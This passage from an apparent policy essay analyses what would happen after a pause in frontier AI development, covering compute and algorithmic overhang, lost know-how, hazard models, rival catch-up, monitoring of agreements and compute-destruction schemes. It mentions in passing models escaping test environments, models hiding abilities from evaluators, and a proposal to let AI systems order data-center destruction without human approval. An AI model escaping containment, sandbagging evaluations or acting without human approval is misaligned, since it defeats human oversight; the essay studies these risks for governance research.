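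The ten-year rows are the least reliable. Growing fifteenfold a year for ten years would multiply effective compute by more than 500 billion, which is not credible. Without a pause, growth would probably slow as data centers and chip factories took longer to build. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. It estimates that models would first complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. If growth would have slowed anyway, a long pause would delay AI less than the table suggests.

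Faster progress before a pause has the opposite effect. If help from AI has doubled the normal pace, the accumulated chips and methods would make up for only half as many years of progress at that faster pace, unless AI also speeds up research during the pause.

### Which input matters most?

The share of growth that continues, s, has the largest effect. For a five-year pause with a one-year rebuild time, raising s from its low value to its high one cuts the lasting delay from 5.4 years to 3.2 and increases the progress waiting from 0.6 years to 2.8. With s fixed at 0.22, lengthening the rebuild time from three months to two years increases the delay only from 4.1 years to 5.5 and barely changes the progress waiting.

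Research on methods mostly determines how large s could be. Replacing the middle case's gain in methods with the high case's 32-fold gain raises s from 0.22 to 0.41 over five years, while using the high case's chips instead raises it only to 0.28. The evidence on methods is also weaker than the evidence on chips. Epoch AI notes that models improved over one recent year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that methods and data can advance without larger runs. But if past gains came mostly from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, fewer of those gains would continue under a cap.

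Chip supply mostly determines how small s could be. If governments stopped chip production but let research continue at its starting level, s would be about 0.03. If they restricted both, developers would resume after five years with slightly less effective compute than they had when the pause began.

A larger share of the world's chips would make less difference. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Doubling that share would add about three months of normal progress to the jump. OpenAI could also double its share without a pause, so doing so wouldn't reduce the lasting delay.

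### When would lost know-how outweigh the accumulated chips and methods?

The two effects cancel when the rebuild time R equals s × T ÷ (1 − s), because the lasting delay then equals the length of the pause. If the rebuild takes longer, developers end up further behind the trend than if they had resumed where they stopped.

In the middle case, the break-even rebuild time is six months for a one-year pause, 17 months for a five-year pause and a little over two years for a ten-year pause. The assumed rebuild times are shorter, at three months, one year and two years, so the gains from chips and methods slightly outweigh the lost know-how. If the rebuild time continued to be a fifth of the length of the pause, lost know-how would outweigh those gains once the pause passed about 13 years. That threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. Lost know-how would already outweigh the gains after a ten-year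 pause if the rebuild took only two or three months longer than assumed.

In the low case, lost know-how has a larger effect than accumulated chips and methods from the first year onward. So little has accumulated by then that the loss would outweigh it if rebuilding the know-how took more than about six weeks. In the high case, chips and methods still have a much larger effect after ten years, when rebuilding would have to take more than seven years to cancel their benefit.

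The kind of pause matters more than its length. If a five-year pause only capped large training runs, while researchers stayed busy and sales grew, capability could jump sharply once the cap was lifted, and few skills would be lost. A two-year ban that caused a slump and scattered the teams could lead to almost no jump when it ended, and the industry could need a year to recover.

### How fast would the jump be?

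Chips and methods accumulated during a pause do not improve a model until a developer uses them to train it. If producing the first new model took as long as replacing deleted weights, even an intact team would probably need six to ten months.

Research, debugging and testing would limit progress more than raw computing speed would. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If its network could keep all the chips working together, it could in principle take about six days to repeat a training run that takes 100,000 H100s three months. Developers would more likely use the extra power for a larger run. They would still have to choose among untested methods, fix faults that appear only at the new scale, and check how the model behaves.

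A cautious developer would also split the increase into smaller steps. In the three-year illustration, it could replace the 47-fold increase in effective compute with two increases of about sevenfold each, and use the first model to find problems before training the second. A single step would be risky but not unprecedented, since OpenAI is thought to have used about 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3.

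If the developer took the whole step with one model over eight months, on top of the normal progress for those months, it would advance about 3.3 times as fast as before the pause. If it spread the step over two models and 16 months, it would advance a little more than twice as fast. After that, its pace would fall back to what the supply of new chips and methods allowed.

Some gains could come sooner. If the pause had prohibited post-training, a developer might post-train a stored model with better methods in weeks. It could also stop serving some customers and immediately run many more copies of its best existing model on research. The copies would be no more capable than before, but they could write code, run experiments and test new models around the clock. If AI could already do most of that work when the pause began, both the rebuild and the first new model might take much less time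 than estimated here.

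## Would restarting be more dangerous than never having paused?

The argument that a pause would backfire has three premises. Capability would rise faster after a pause than it would have without one. Faster change would leave less time to notice and correct faults in new models. And the years gained would not make up for this, because safety researchers would have spent them studying models weaker than the dangerous ones.

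*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), includes a version of this argument in a list of 14 ways a pause could go wrong. In this version, chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends, in a world that has had no chance to learn from weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and then nobody could control them. Bostrom favors moving quickly toward very capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

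### How gradual would progress be without a pause?

Capability probably would rise faster for a while after a pause. By the middle estimate given earlier, a little more than a year of normal progress would be available when development resumed after a five-year pause. But the argument that restarting would be more dangerous also assumes that progress without a pause would be fairly gradual, which might not be true.

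MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand such AIs to run much faster. They compare this with the emergence of humans, which was gradual from a human point of view but too fast for other animals to adapt to it.

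Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a hardware overhang can appear without any pause, because the chips that trained a model can run it once training ends. Suppose that 100,000 H100s have just trained a model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. Running the model takes about two operations per weight, so the chips could in principle produce 200 million tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that rate, they could run 200,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens a second. If the world's stock of chips grew eightfold during a pause, the number of copies could rise to 1.6 million.

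The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses this gap between the cost of training and running a model to estimate how fast a takeoff could be. It concludes that if very capable AI is near, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly raise the takeoff's maximum speed, partly because developers could run more AI researchers at the start. That supports the case against a pause. But increasing investment has the same effect in the post's model, and companies are already investing more.

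The 18-month scenario in Gan runs from automated coding to AI better than top experts. Without a pause, the company covers the upper half of that range in the last three months. After a one-year pause at the beginning, it would cover the same half in about two months. On these assumptions, the pause makes a very fast period somewhat faster, and developers would have little time to react in either case.

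### How much time would developers lose?

Developers make models safer largely by testing each new model, changing its training to correct faults such as misleading users or breaking rules, and testing again. They also use the last well-tested model to help check the next one. Both methods work less well after a big jump in capability, because the new model's faults may be unfamiliar and the old model may not be able to find them.

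Defenders of a pause reply that a jump reduces working time only if it takes less time than the same progress would normally take. In the three-year illustration given earlier, rebuilding takes six months, after which 18 months of normal progress are available. If the developer made the whole advance with one model in eight months, that model would cover about 26 months of normal progress. The developer would lose 18 months in which it could have studied intermediate models, but its safety researchers would already have had three and a half extra years with the old ones. The loss would be smaller if AI had been about to take over AI research when the pause began, because developers would have rushed through the intermediate models even without a pause.

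The developer could avoid much of the loss by advancing in smaller steps. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, and he prefers restrictions that apply at each new level of capability, with a workable way for developers to get approval for the next model. Accumulated chips would then affect the pace much less. But nothing would enforce those restrictions if the pause collapsed, so the overhang argument is strongest against a pause that ends suddenly.

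Society would also have less time to adapt. Carlsmith shares the worry that a sudden release of built-up progress could harm a society that has not adjusted to it. Yudkowsky and Soares see less benefit in gradual exposure. They argue that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, and that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its developers want. They also argue that releasing smarter models sooner does not solve this problem.

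Exposure alone solves nothing, but it can change what people are willing to do. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to argue for pacing and OpenAI to slow its training. If development had stopped a year earlier, nobody would have had that warning, and the first serious incident might have come after the restart and involved a much more capable model.

### What could safety researchers learn from older models?

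Opponents of a pause expect it to bring back the conditions safety researchers worked under before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers then had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory and toy problems. Opponents say little of this work helped with the language models that came later.

That comparison was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. A pause beginning now would leave them with models that can work on a research project for days and have escaped from test environments. Researchers would have much more to study, and the models could do some of the research.

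Still, some faults may appear only in stronger models. Researchers can't observe how a model hides its abilities from evaluators if no existing model can do it well. They could train a weaker model to imitate the behavior, but a method that detects the imitation might miss the same behavior when it arises in a stronger model.

Bostrom thinks a pause of a given length improves safety more at a late stage, because once a dangerous system exists, researchers can test it and use its abilities to make it safer. He expects safety progress to be very rapid at first, then slow as researchers run out of easy problems. In his calculations, the best delay at that stage is often months or a few years. This is a reason to save a pause for later, but it does not show that an early pause would be worse than none. Bostrom separately argues that an early pause could be worse than none because, if it seemed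 pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

Carlsmith weighs the benefit of a delay against the other dangers people face while they wait for safe superintelligence, which might greatly reduce those dangers. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent a year. On these figures, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks would be easy for at least a few years. A three-year pause would therefore have to lower the risk by 0.3 to 3 percentage points, after subtracting any danger added by the overhang. Bostrom considers only people alive today and assumes a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, so on his figures each year of delay would have to reduce AI risk by more.

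Carlsmith also notes that human safety researchers are few and slow, so he hopes AI systems will do much of the work. A pause would have to leave enough computing power for this. A rule that reserved all computing power for customers would allow very little safety research.

### How Gan's model counts danger

Gan combines speed, waiting and safety research in one calculation. The model covers a single company, or lab, and starts from

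speed of advance = φ(F) × √(xK)

where F is capability, K is the lab's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses for capability research. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research with the lab's current models, which rises tenfold between the start and the end of the period.

Gan divides the danger into two parts. A lab faces state hazard for as long as it keeps a model running, so this part adds up month by month, and its size depends on how capable the model is. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. The chance per month of permanently losing control of AI is then

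hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards. If the monthly hazards add up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Under these equations, a lab that slows down takes the same steps but spends more months exposed to state hazard, so its risk rises unless it uses the time to gain safety knowledge. A lab that stops completely has no step hazard while it waits, but state hazard continues because its existing model is still in use.

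A lab that waits a year can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The speed of advance depends on the share of computing power used for development (x) times the total (K), and K is four times as large after a year. The lab can use the other seven-eighths for customers and safety research.

The model's inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause. Gan assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally and that three-quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk. One group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent.

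### If nobody learns anything during the pause

Suppose safety research is useless, so S stays at zero. If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start of the period, waiting adds only 0.028 to H because the model in use is still fairly safe. Computing power keeps growing during the pause. When the lab resumes, again with half of its computing power in research, it advances twice as fast at first and about a third faster at the end. It therefore spends less time with the most dangerous models in use, which lowers H by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, from 75 percent to about 70 percent.

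In this model, the accumulated computing power makes the restart safer, while opponents of a pause predict the opposite. This result comes from the model's assumption that step hazard, the monthly danger from a lab's steps, is proportional to the lab's speed. If a lab advances twice as fast, the monthly danger doubles, but the steps take half as many months, so their total danger is unchanged.

The argument that faster change leaves less time to correct faults contradicts this assumption. Gan acknowledges the problem, citing Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). If step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

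On Gan's figures, step hazard accounts for half of the original H, or about 0.69, and the pause lowers H by 0.173 overall. The benefit would vanish if the faster pace made each step 25 percent more dangerous on average. That increase is quite plausible, because the lab would be moving nearly 40 percent faster through the upper half of the capability range. The reduction of 4.7 points is therefore weak evidence that a pause without safety progress would help.

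A later pause is worse because the lab keeps using a more dangerous model while it waits. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe even if step hazard is proportional to speed. By then the lab has made only about a third of the total advance, but its model is already nearly ten times as dangerous per month as the first one.

A slowdown would be worse than an early pause if safety research were useless. If the lab used 7.7 percent of its computing power for capability research throughout, it would finish 12 months late. The chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points because the lab would spend longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones.

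An early pause also lowers the risk by less under other assumptions. If the period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 2.3 percentage points. If the original chance were 10 percent, with everything else scaled in proportion, the pause would lower it by about 1.2 points, to 8.8 percent.

### If safety research works

The answer changes if the lab learns something useful during the pause. The AI Futures Project judged that strict safety rules could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause with no growth in computing power. He calculates that, for the pause to reduce the risk that much, each month of safety research using 5 percent of the lab's computing power would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how much hazard such research removes, and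 Gan calls this the central unknown.

The table shows the results when safety research is that productive. The pause starts at month 10 in the second row, at month 1.5 in the third, and immediately in the last two.

| What the lab does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Never pauses | 75% |
| Uses all computing power for customers for a year, then resumes research at full effort | 63% |
| Moves its research computing power to safety for a year, then resumes research at full effort | 20% |
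| Moves its research computing power to safety for a year, then follows its original path a year late | 15% |
| Uses all computing power for safety for a year, then follows its original path and puts all spare computing power into safety | 2% |

What the lab does during the pause has by far the largest effect. The lab that only serves customers still learns a little about safety, mainly from watching its models in use, but at half the usual rate. The lab in the last row learns the most but serves no customers for 30 months, which few companies could survive.

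If safety research works, a faster restart is more dangerous, as opponents of a pause fear. The lab that resumes at full effort ends with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 15 percent for the one that returns to its original pace, because catching up leaves it less time to learn about safety before it reaches the most dangerous levels. The accumulated computing power therefore adds to the risk if the lab rushes, whereas it slightly reduces the risk if safety research is useless. When safety research works, even the lab that rushes is much safer than it would have been without the pause.

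These results also leave more room for error. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, moving research computing power to safety for a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, from 75 to 54 percent. The pause would then do more harm than good only if the danger after the restart were more than about three-quarters higher than Gan assumes.

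Gan also tests the worry that lessons from older models will not apply to newer ones. In one version, half of the lab's safety knowledge becomes useless as capability rises from the bottom of the range to the top. In that version, an immediate pause followed by a return to the original pace lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60.

If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause moves from the start to month 9.2. That is closer to Bostrom's advice, but it gains only about three points over pausing immediately. Bostrom's preference for a late pause depends partly on keeping the dangerous system out of general use while researchers study it. In Gan's model, the lab's existing AI system stays in use during the pause, so the harm from waiting rises steeply with capability.

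Most of the benefit remains even with the large knowledge loss that Gan tests. The results would be worse if methods researchers developed on older models gave them false confidence in newer ones. Safety knowledge in Gan's model can lose value but never do harm, so the model leaves out this possibility.

### What would forgetting do to the danger?

Gan's lab resumes development with all its skills intact, whereas a real lab might need months or years to rebuild them. Chips and methods would go on accumulating during that time, so lost know-how would delay the jump in capability without making it smaller.

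The extra waiting would do little harm after an early pause. In Gan's scenario, six more months with the first model would add about 0.014 to H, while six more months with the model the lab has at month 12.8 would add nearly ten times as much. A government that expected a slow restart would therefore have one more reason to pause before the models in use were very dangerous.

Less experienced teams would also make more mistakes, some of which could change how a model behaves without hurting its test scores. Fogbank depended on an impurity that nobody had known was essential. Similarly, an AI developer's old models might be honest partly because of a data filter or post-training stage that nobody had thought important. A new team that replaced much of the training recipe after a pause could remove that step without realizing it mattered.

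In Gan's model, if safety research had achieved nothing, such mistakes would cancel the benefit of an early pause if they made each step only about 25 percent more dangerous. The faster pace would probably add some danger too, so the mistakes would need to add less than that.

Safety skills could fade too, though probably unevenly. In most kinds of pause, researchers could keep looking for ways to make existing models misbehave and examining how they work inside. Safety staff would get much less practice at skills that depend on new frontier models, such as watching for warning signs during a very large training run, designing tests for abilities that no earlier model had, and deciding under commercial pressure whether the evidence is good enough for a release. After five years without a frontier release, a company might have safety staff who have never assessed a new frontier model.

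Outside evaluators would face the same problem, and they might also lose funding if there were no new models to test. The tests would also go out of date. A test that separated safe from unsafe models in 2026 might be too easy to reveal much about a model trained with 20 times the effective compute.

Retention rates from industry give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose a lab's safety knowledge has halved the hazard twice, leaving a quarter of the original danger. If the lab dismissed its safety team and the knowledge faded at the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed, 61 percent of it would remain after a year. That is equivalent to about 1.2 halvings, so the hazard would be about 70 percent higher than when the pause began. If the lab kept the team working at the usual level, the hazard would still fall, because a year of safety research adds about 1.5 halvings in Gan's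 scenario. The true rate of loss could be much lower, since safety research is very different from building airliners and much of it survives in papers and code.

A greater worry is that skill in building models may come back sooner than skill in judging them. A rebuilt training team can repeat an old run and compare the error curve with the original. A safety team has no equally clear sign that its judgment has recovered, because the faults it overlooks don't appear in its results. A developer could test the safety team by having another group plant hidden faults in a model, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and seeing whether the team finds them. The developer could delay the first large training run until the team did at least as well as it had before the pause.

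The kind of pause would influence which skills faded first. If a ban on capability research left safety research well funded, some former model builders could move into safety, and the field might restart with more safety experts than it had before. If investment collapsed, companies would probably keep the staff who served paying customers and cut those who worked on the dangers of future models.

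## How would rivals and the terms of an agreement change the restart?

Rivals would make it harder for a developer to restart slowly. Each country and company would have to consider what the others had kept through the pause, and if one of them moved early, a careful restart could turn into a race.

### How far behind are the followers?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests on one scale. On that scale, according to Epoch AI, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be up to nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

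Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent difference between the two countries' best models in Stanford University's AI Index. But a small difference in scores can take months to close. If the best score rose by 5 percent a year, a gap of 2.7 percent would equal more than six months of progress.

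Models with published weights have also been close to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Anyone could keep using them during a pause, so a follower would never have to restart from nothing.

Know-how would probably fade at different rates in different countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading companies in the United States with dozens of strong ones in China. If one of the three American companies broke up its training team, the country would lose a large share of its experience with the largest runs. China would lose less if one of its companies did the same, although Chinese teams have had fewer chips to practice on.

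The pause could also narrow the gap between developers. If the rules froze capability at the level of the best existing model, companies below that level could keep improving until they reached it. After a year or two, many developers might have caught up, each with a reason to resume development before the others.

### What does a follower gain by copying?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave China with nothing new to copy from the United States.

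Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses this as an equation:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

Here a is the progress from the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Progress from copying is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research when the halt begins. If copying closes 13 percent of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

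In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up over time, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share; Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The simple equation gives shares from 58 percent for an eight-month lead to 94 percent for a four-month lead.

A rival could close the gap much faster by stealing the leader's newest weights. It would match the leader's capability immediately, though it might still lack the capacity to build the next model. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against a foreign government. A leader that used a pause to improve its security might therefore end up with a larger lead than if it had raced.

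A country can safely pause alone for no longer than its rivals need to catch up, and that time has to include any rebuilding. If rivals needed 12 months to catch up and the leader needed three months to rebuild, the leader would have to start rebuilding after nine months.

How much a pause by one country reduces the danger depends on what the follower does afterward. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. This estimate assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI better than top human experts, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the follower goes on to reach the same level, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

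### Why would a joint pause get harder to keep?

A joint pause removes the 12-month limit while both countries comply. Gan asks how long they would have reason to comply. If the follower secretly resumed development a year into the pause, it would be no closer to the leader's capability than at the start, but it would have more chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's other model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

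This shortens the response window, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. Gan calculates this window as the catch-up time minus the time the country needs to restart, which is zero in the main example.

Each country values a joint pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that its rival does not answer at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the rival restarts and both countries end up in the race. If the probability of getting caught is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than 2.5 once p exceeds 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

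If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m per month, their chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, on the same scale as the other values, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. That limits m to about 0.056, so the response window, w, must be at least 6.9 months.

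Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. The table shows how other assumptions change that date in a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
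| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not copy | Never begins |

If monitoring costs half as much, the limit falls at month 31.8 because a cheater that started later could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart at the end of the pause.

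The last row suggests that agreements between near equals may be harder to enforce. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much.

### How reliable is the 18.9-month limit?

Gan chose the values behind this limit for illustration, without evidence about how governments would weigh survival against control of AI. The follower in the example also has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks too, cooperation can last only 12.4 months.

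Computing power may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. If it grew 1.9-fold a year, as in the slower of the earlier building scenarios, a secret program would need about 41 months, rather than the example's 18.9, to gain the same speed. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the catch-up time would hardly fall.

The secret program in Gan's example also has the follower's full research capacity, which would be hard to hide if inspectors were watching most of the country's chips. In Gan's model, a project with 1.5 percent of those chips would do its own research about an eighth as fast, though it could still copy any methods that others had published.

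A temporary lead might not help much, either. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use its lead while it lasts, for example to gain a military advantage.

The agreement also depends on each country believing that its rival would restart if it did. When Gan assumes an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, rather than the lower risk in the main example, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable at first. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the threat believable. In this case, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

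The exact dates therefore deserve little weight. Much weaker assumptions are enough to support the more general point that a frozen lead offers less protection as computing power grows.

### Limits based on breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, at a year or more. A proposal published in September 2026 would apply the same idea to AI by capping capability at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to build dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means AI that could fully automate its own improvement or help somebody carry out a biological attack. The target is that long so that the actual breakout time would probably still be at least a year if the estimate were badly wrong.

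The proposal's author thinks fully automated AI research may be only one or two years away at the current pace. If so, today's best models are already above the limit. The author therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which would also stop competitors from distilling them.

Limits on chips could replace some of the deletions. A newer model with half as many chips might give the same breakout time as an older model with the full number. If somebody published a much more efficient algorithm, the authority running the pause could lower the permitted capability level or the number of chips each organization may hold.

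Such adjustments would probably be necessary, because under the growth assumptions in Gan's model, a breakout time of two years would fall to about 16 months after one year of pause and to less than ten months after two years. To keep it at two years, governments would have to stop computing power from growing or delete more models. Lost know-how would lengthen breakout time only if the potential cheater had lost it too.

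Verifying that a model has been deleted would be harder than verifying Iran's uranium stockpile, because inspectors could weigh uranium but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model on a hard drive. By the earlier estimate, an intact team would need six to ten months to retrain a deleted model, so deletion could add that much to a country's breakout time. It would add nothing if the country had secretly kept a copy or if the model's weights had already been published.

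The Iran deal also shows how quickly the margin can disappear. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment program, and within a few years American officials estimated that its breakout time had fallen to weeks.

### Raising the limit in steps

Another way to slow a restart is to keep a limit on training runs and raise it gradually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how signatories could decide when to raise the limit. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties it surveys specifies conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a country can leave.

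A country must give three months' notice to leave the Biological Weapons Convention and a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, so when Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, the other navies had until the end of 1936 to prepare.

For AI, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

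The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts to build a data center. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short for a notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

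By the earlier estimates, four months would be enough for an intact team to prepare for pretraining, but not for a dispersed one. If one member left the agreement, members that had let their teams break up could fall behind the one that had kept its team together.

Finke also warns that a fixed end date would encourage developers to prepare if they expected the agreement to lapse. Several companies might then have very large training runs ready to start on the same day.

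Raising the limit in steps would spread out the use of accumulated chips. If a limit of 10^24 FLOP tripled every six months, it would take a little over two and a half years to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But methods would still improve during the pause, and after five years they could make a training run of the same size 2.4 times as effective by the middle estimate and 32 times by the high one. To prevent a jump in the high case, regulators would have to set the first limit at about a thirtieth of the largest run before the pause.

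A step might also turn out to be a mistake and could be hard to reverse. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that governments may need to monitor even small clusters of chips if those clusters can run catastrophically dangerous models. A limit on large training runs would not stop anyone from running copies of a dangerous model that already existed.

### Limiting chips instead

Limiting factories to replacing broken chips would leave no hardware overhang to exploit if the agreement collapsed. It would also keep the follower's catch-up time from falling as it does in Gan's example.

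Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests starting by banning the construction of new data centers and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. If that proved unsafe, governments could switch to holding software back and adding chips. Switching the other way would mean destroying valuable equipment, which people would be very reluctant to do.

According to Forethought, the main drawback is that better software is probably a more dangerous route to capability than more computing power. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas a more efficient design may reason in internal numbers that people cannot follow. Better software is also likely to leak to secret projects. A small legal stock of chips would make those projects more important, since 100,000 hidden chips matter far more when the world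 has one million than when it has a hundred million.

### Plan A and compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* takes the opposite approach, holding software back and letting computing power grow. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the two governments take control of new chips and find about 98.5 percent of existing ones. They move the chips to data centers that both sides can inspect, then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.

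During the five-year pause, very large numbers of human-level AIs work on alignment under close guard. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause could continue indefinitely if the AIs did not solve alignment, but the plan cannot count on unlimited time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller projects build dangerous AI.

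Forethought estimates how fast AI could advance if the agreement failed. In its scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. This is far above the high estimate given earlier because the scenario has AI systems rapidly expanding the economy. The AI Futures Project thinks that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could then take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Gan's rule implies a smaller speedup of about 100-fold by 2040, so the same explosion would take roughly four days.

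Plan A tries to prevent this through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips there would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission. China's data centers would be in Canada, on similar terms. If either country cheated, the other would cut off permission and destroy the cheater's data centers.

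Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the cheater could have copied its new weights elsewhere and prepared to defend its chips. The victim might also decide not to retaliate. It would probably lose its own data centers if it destroyed the cheater's, and to prevent a quick recovery both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots that made up most of their economies.

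China might have a particular reason to hold back. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. After mutual destruction, each country would have only its stored reserves, which would leave China with about a tenth as much as the United States. Forethought suggests letting AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

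The value of Plan A depends partly on how dangerous it would be to have no deal. Forethought points out that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making one faster adds little risk. If the risk without a deal were only 10 percent because a shortage of computing power would have prevented such an explosion, the extra chips could make things much worse. Plan A would also bring China closer to the United States in chips and algorithms, which in Gan's model leaves less time to respond to a secret advance.

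| Term of the agreement | Hardware overhang | Algorithmic overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit that rises in steps | Stays, but developers use it gradually while the limit holds | Stays, and developers can use it from the first step |
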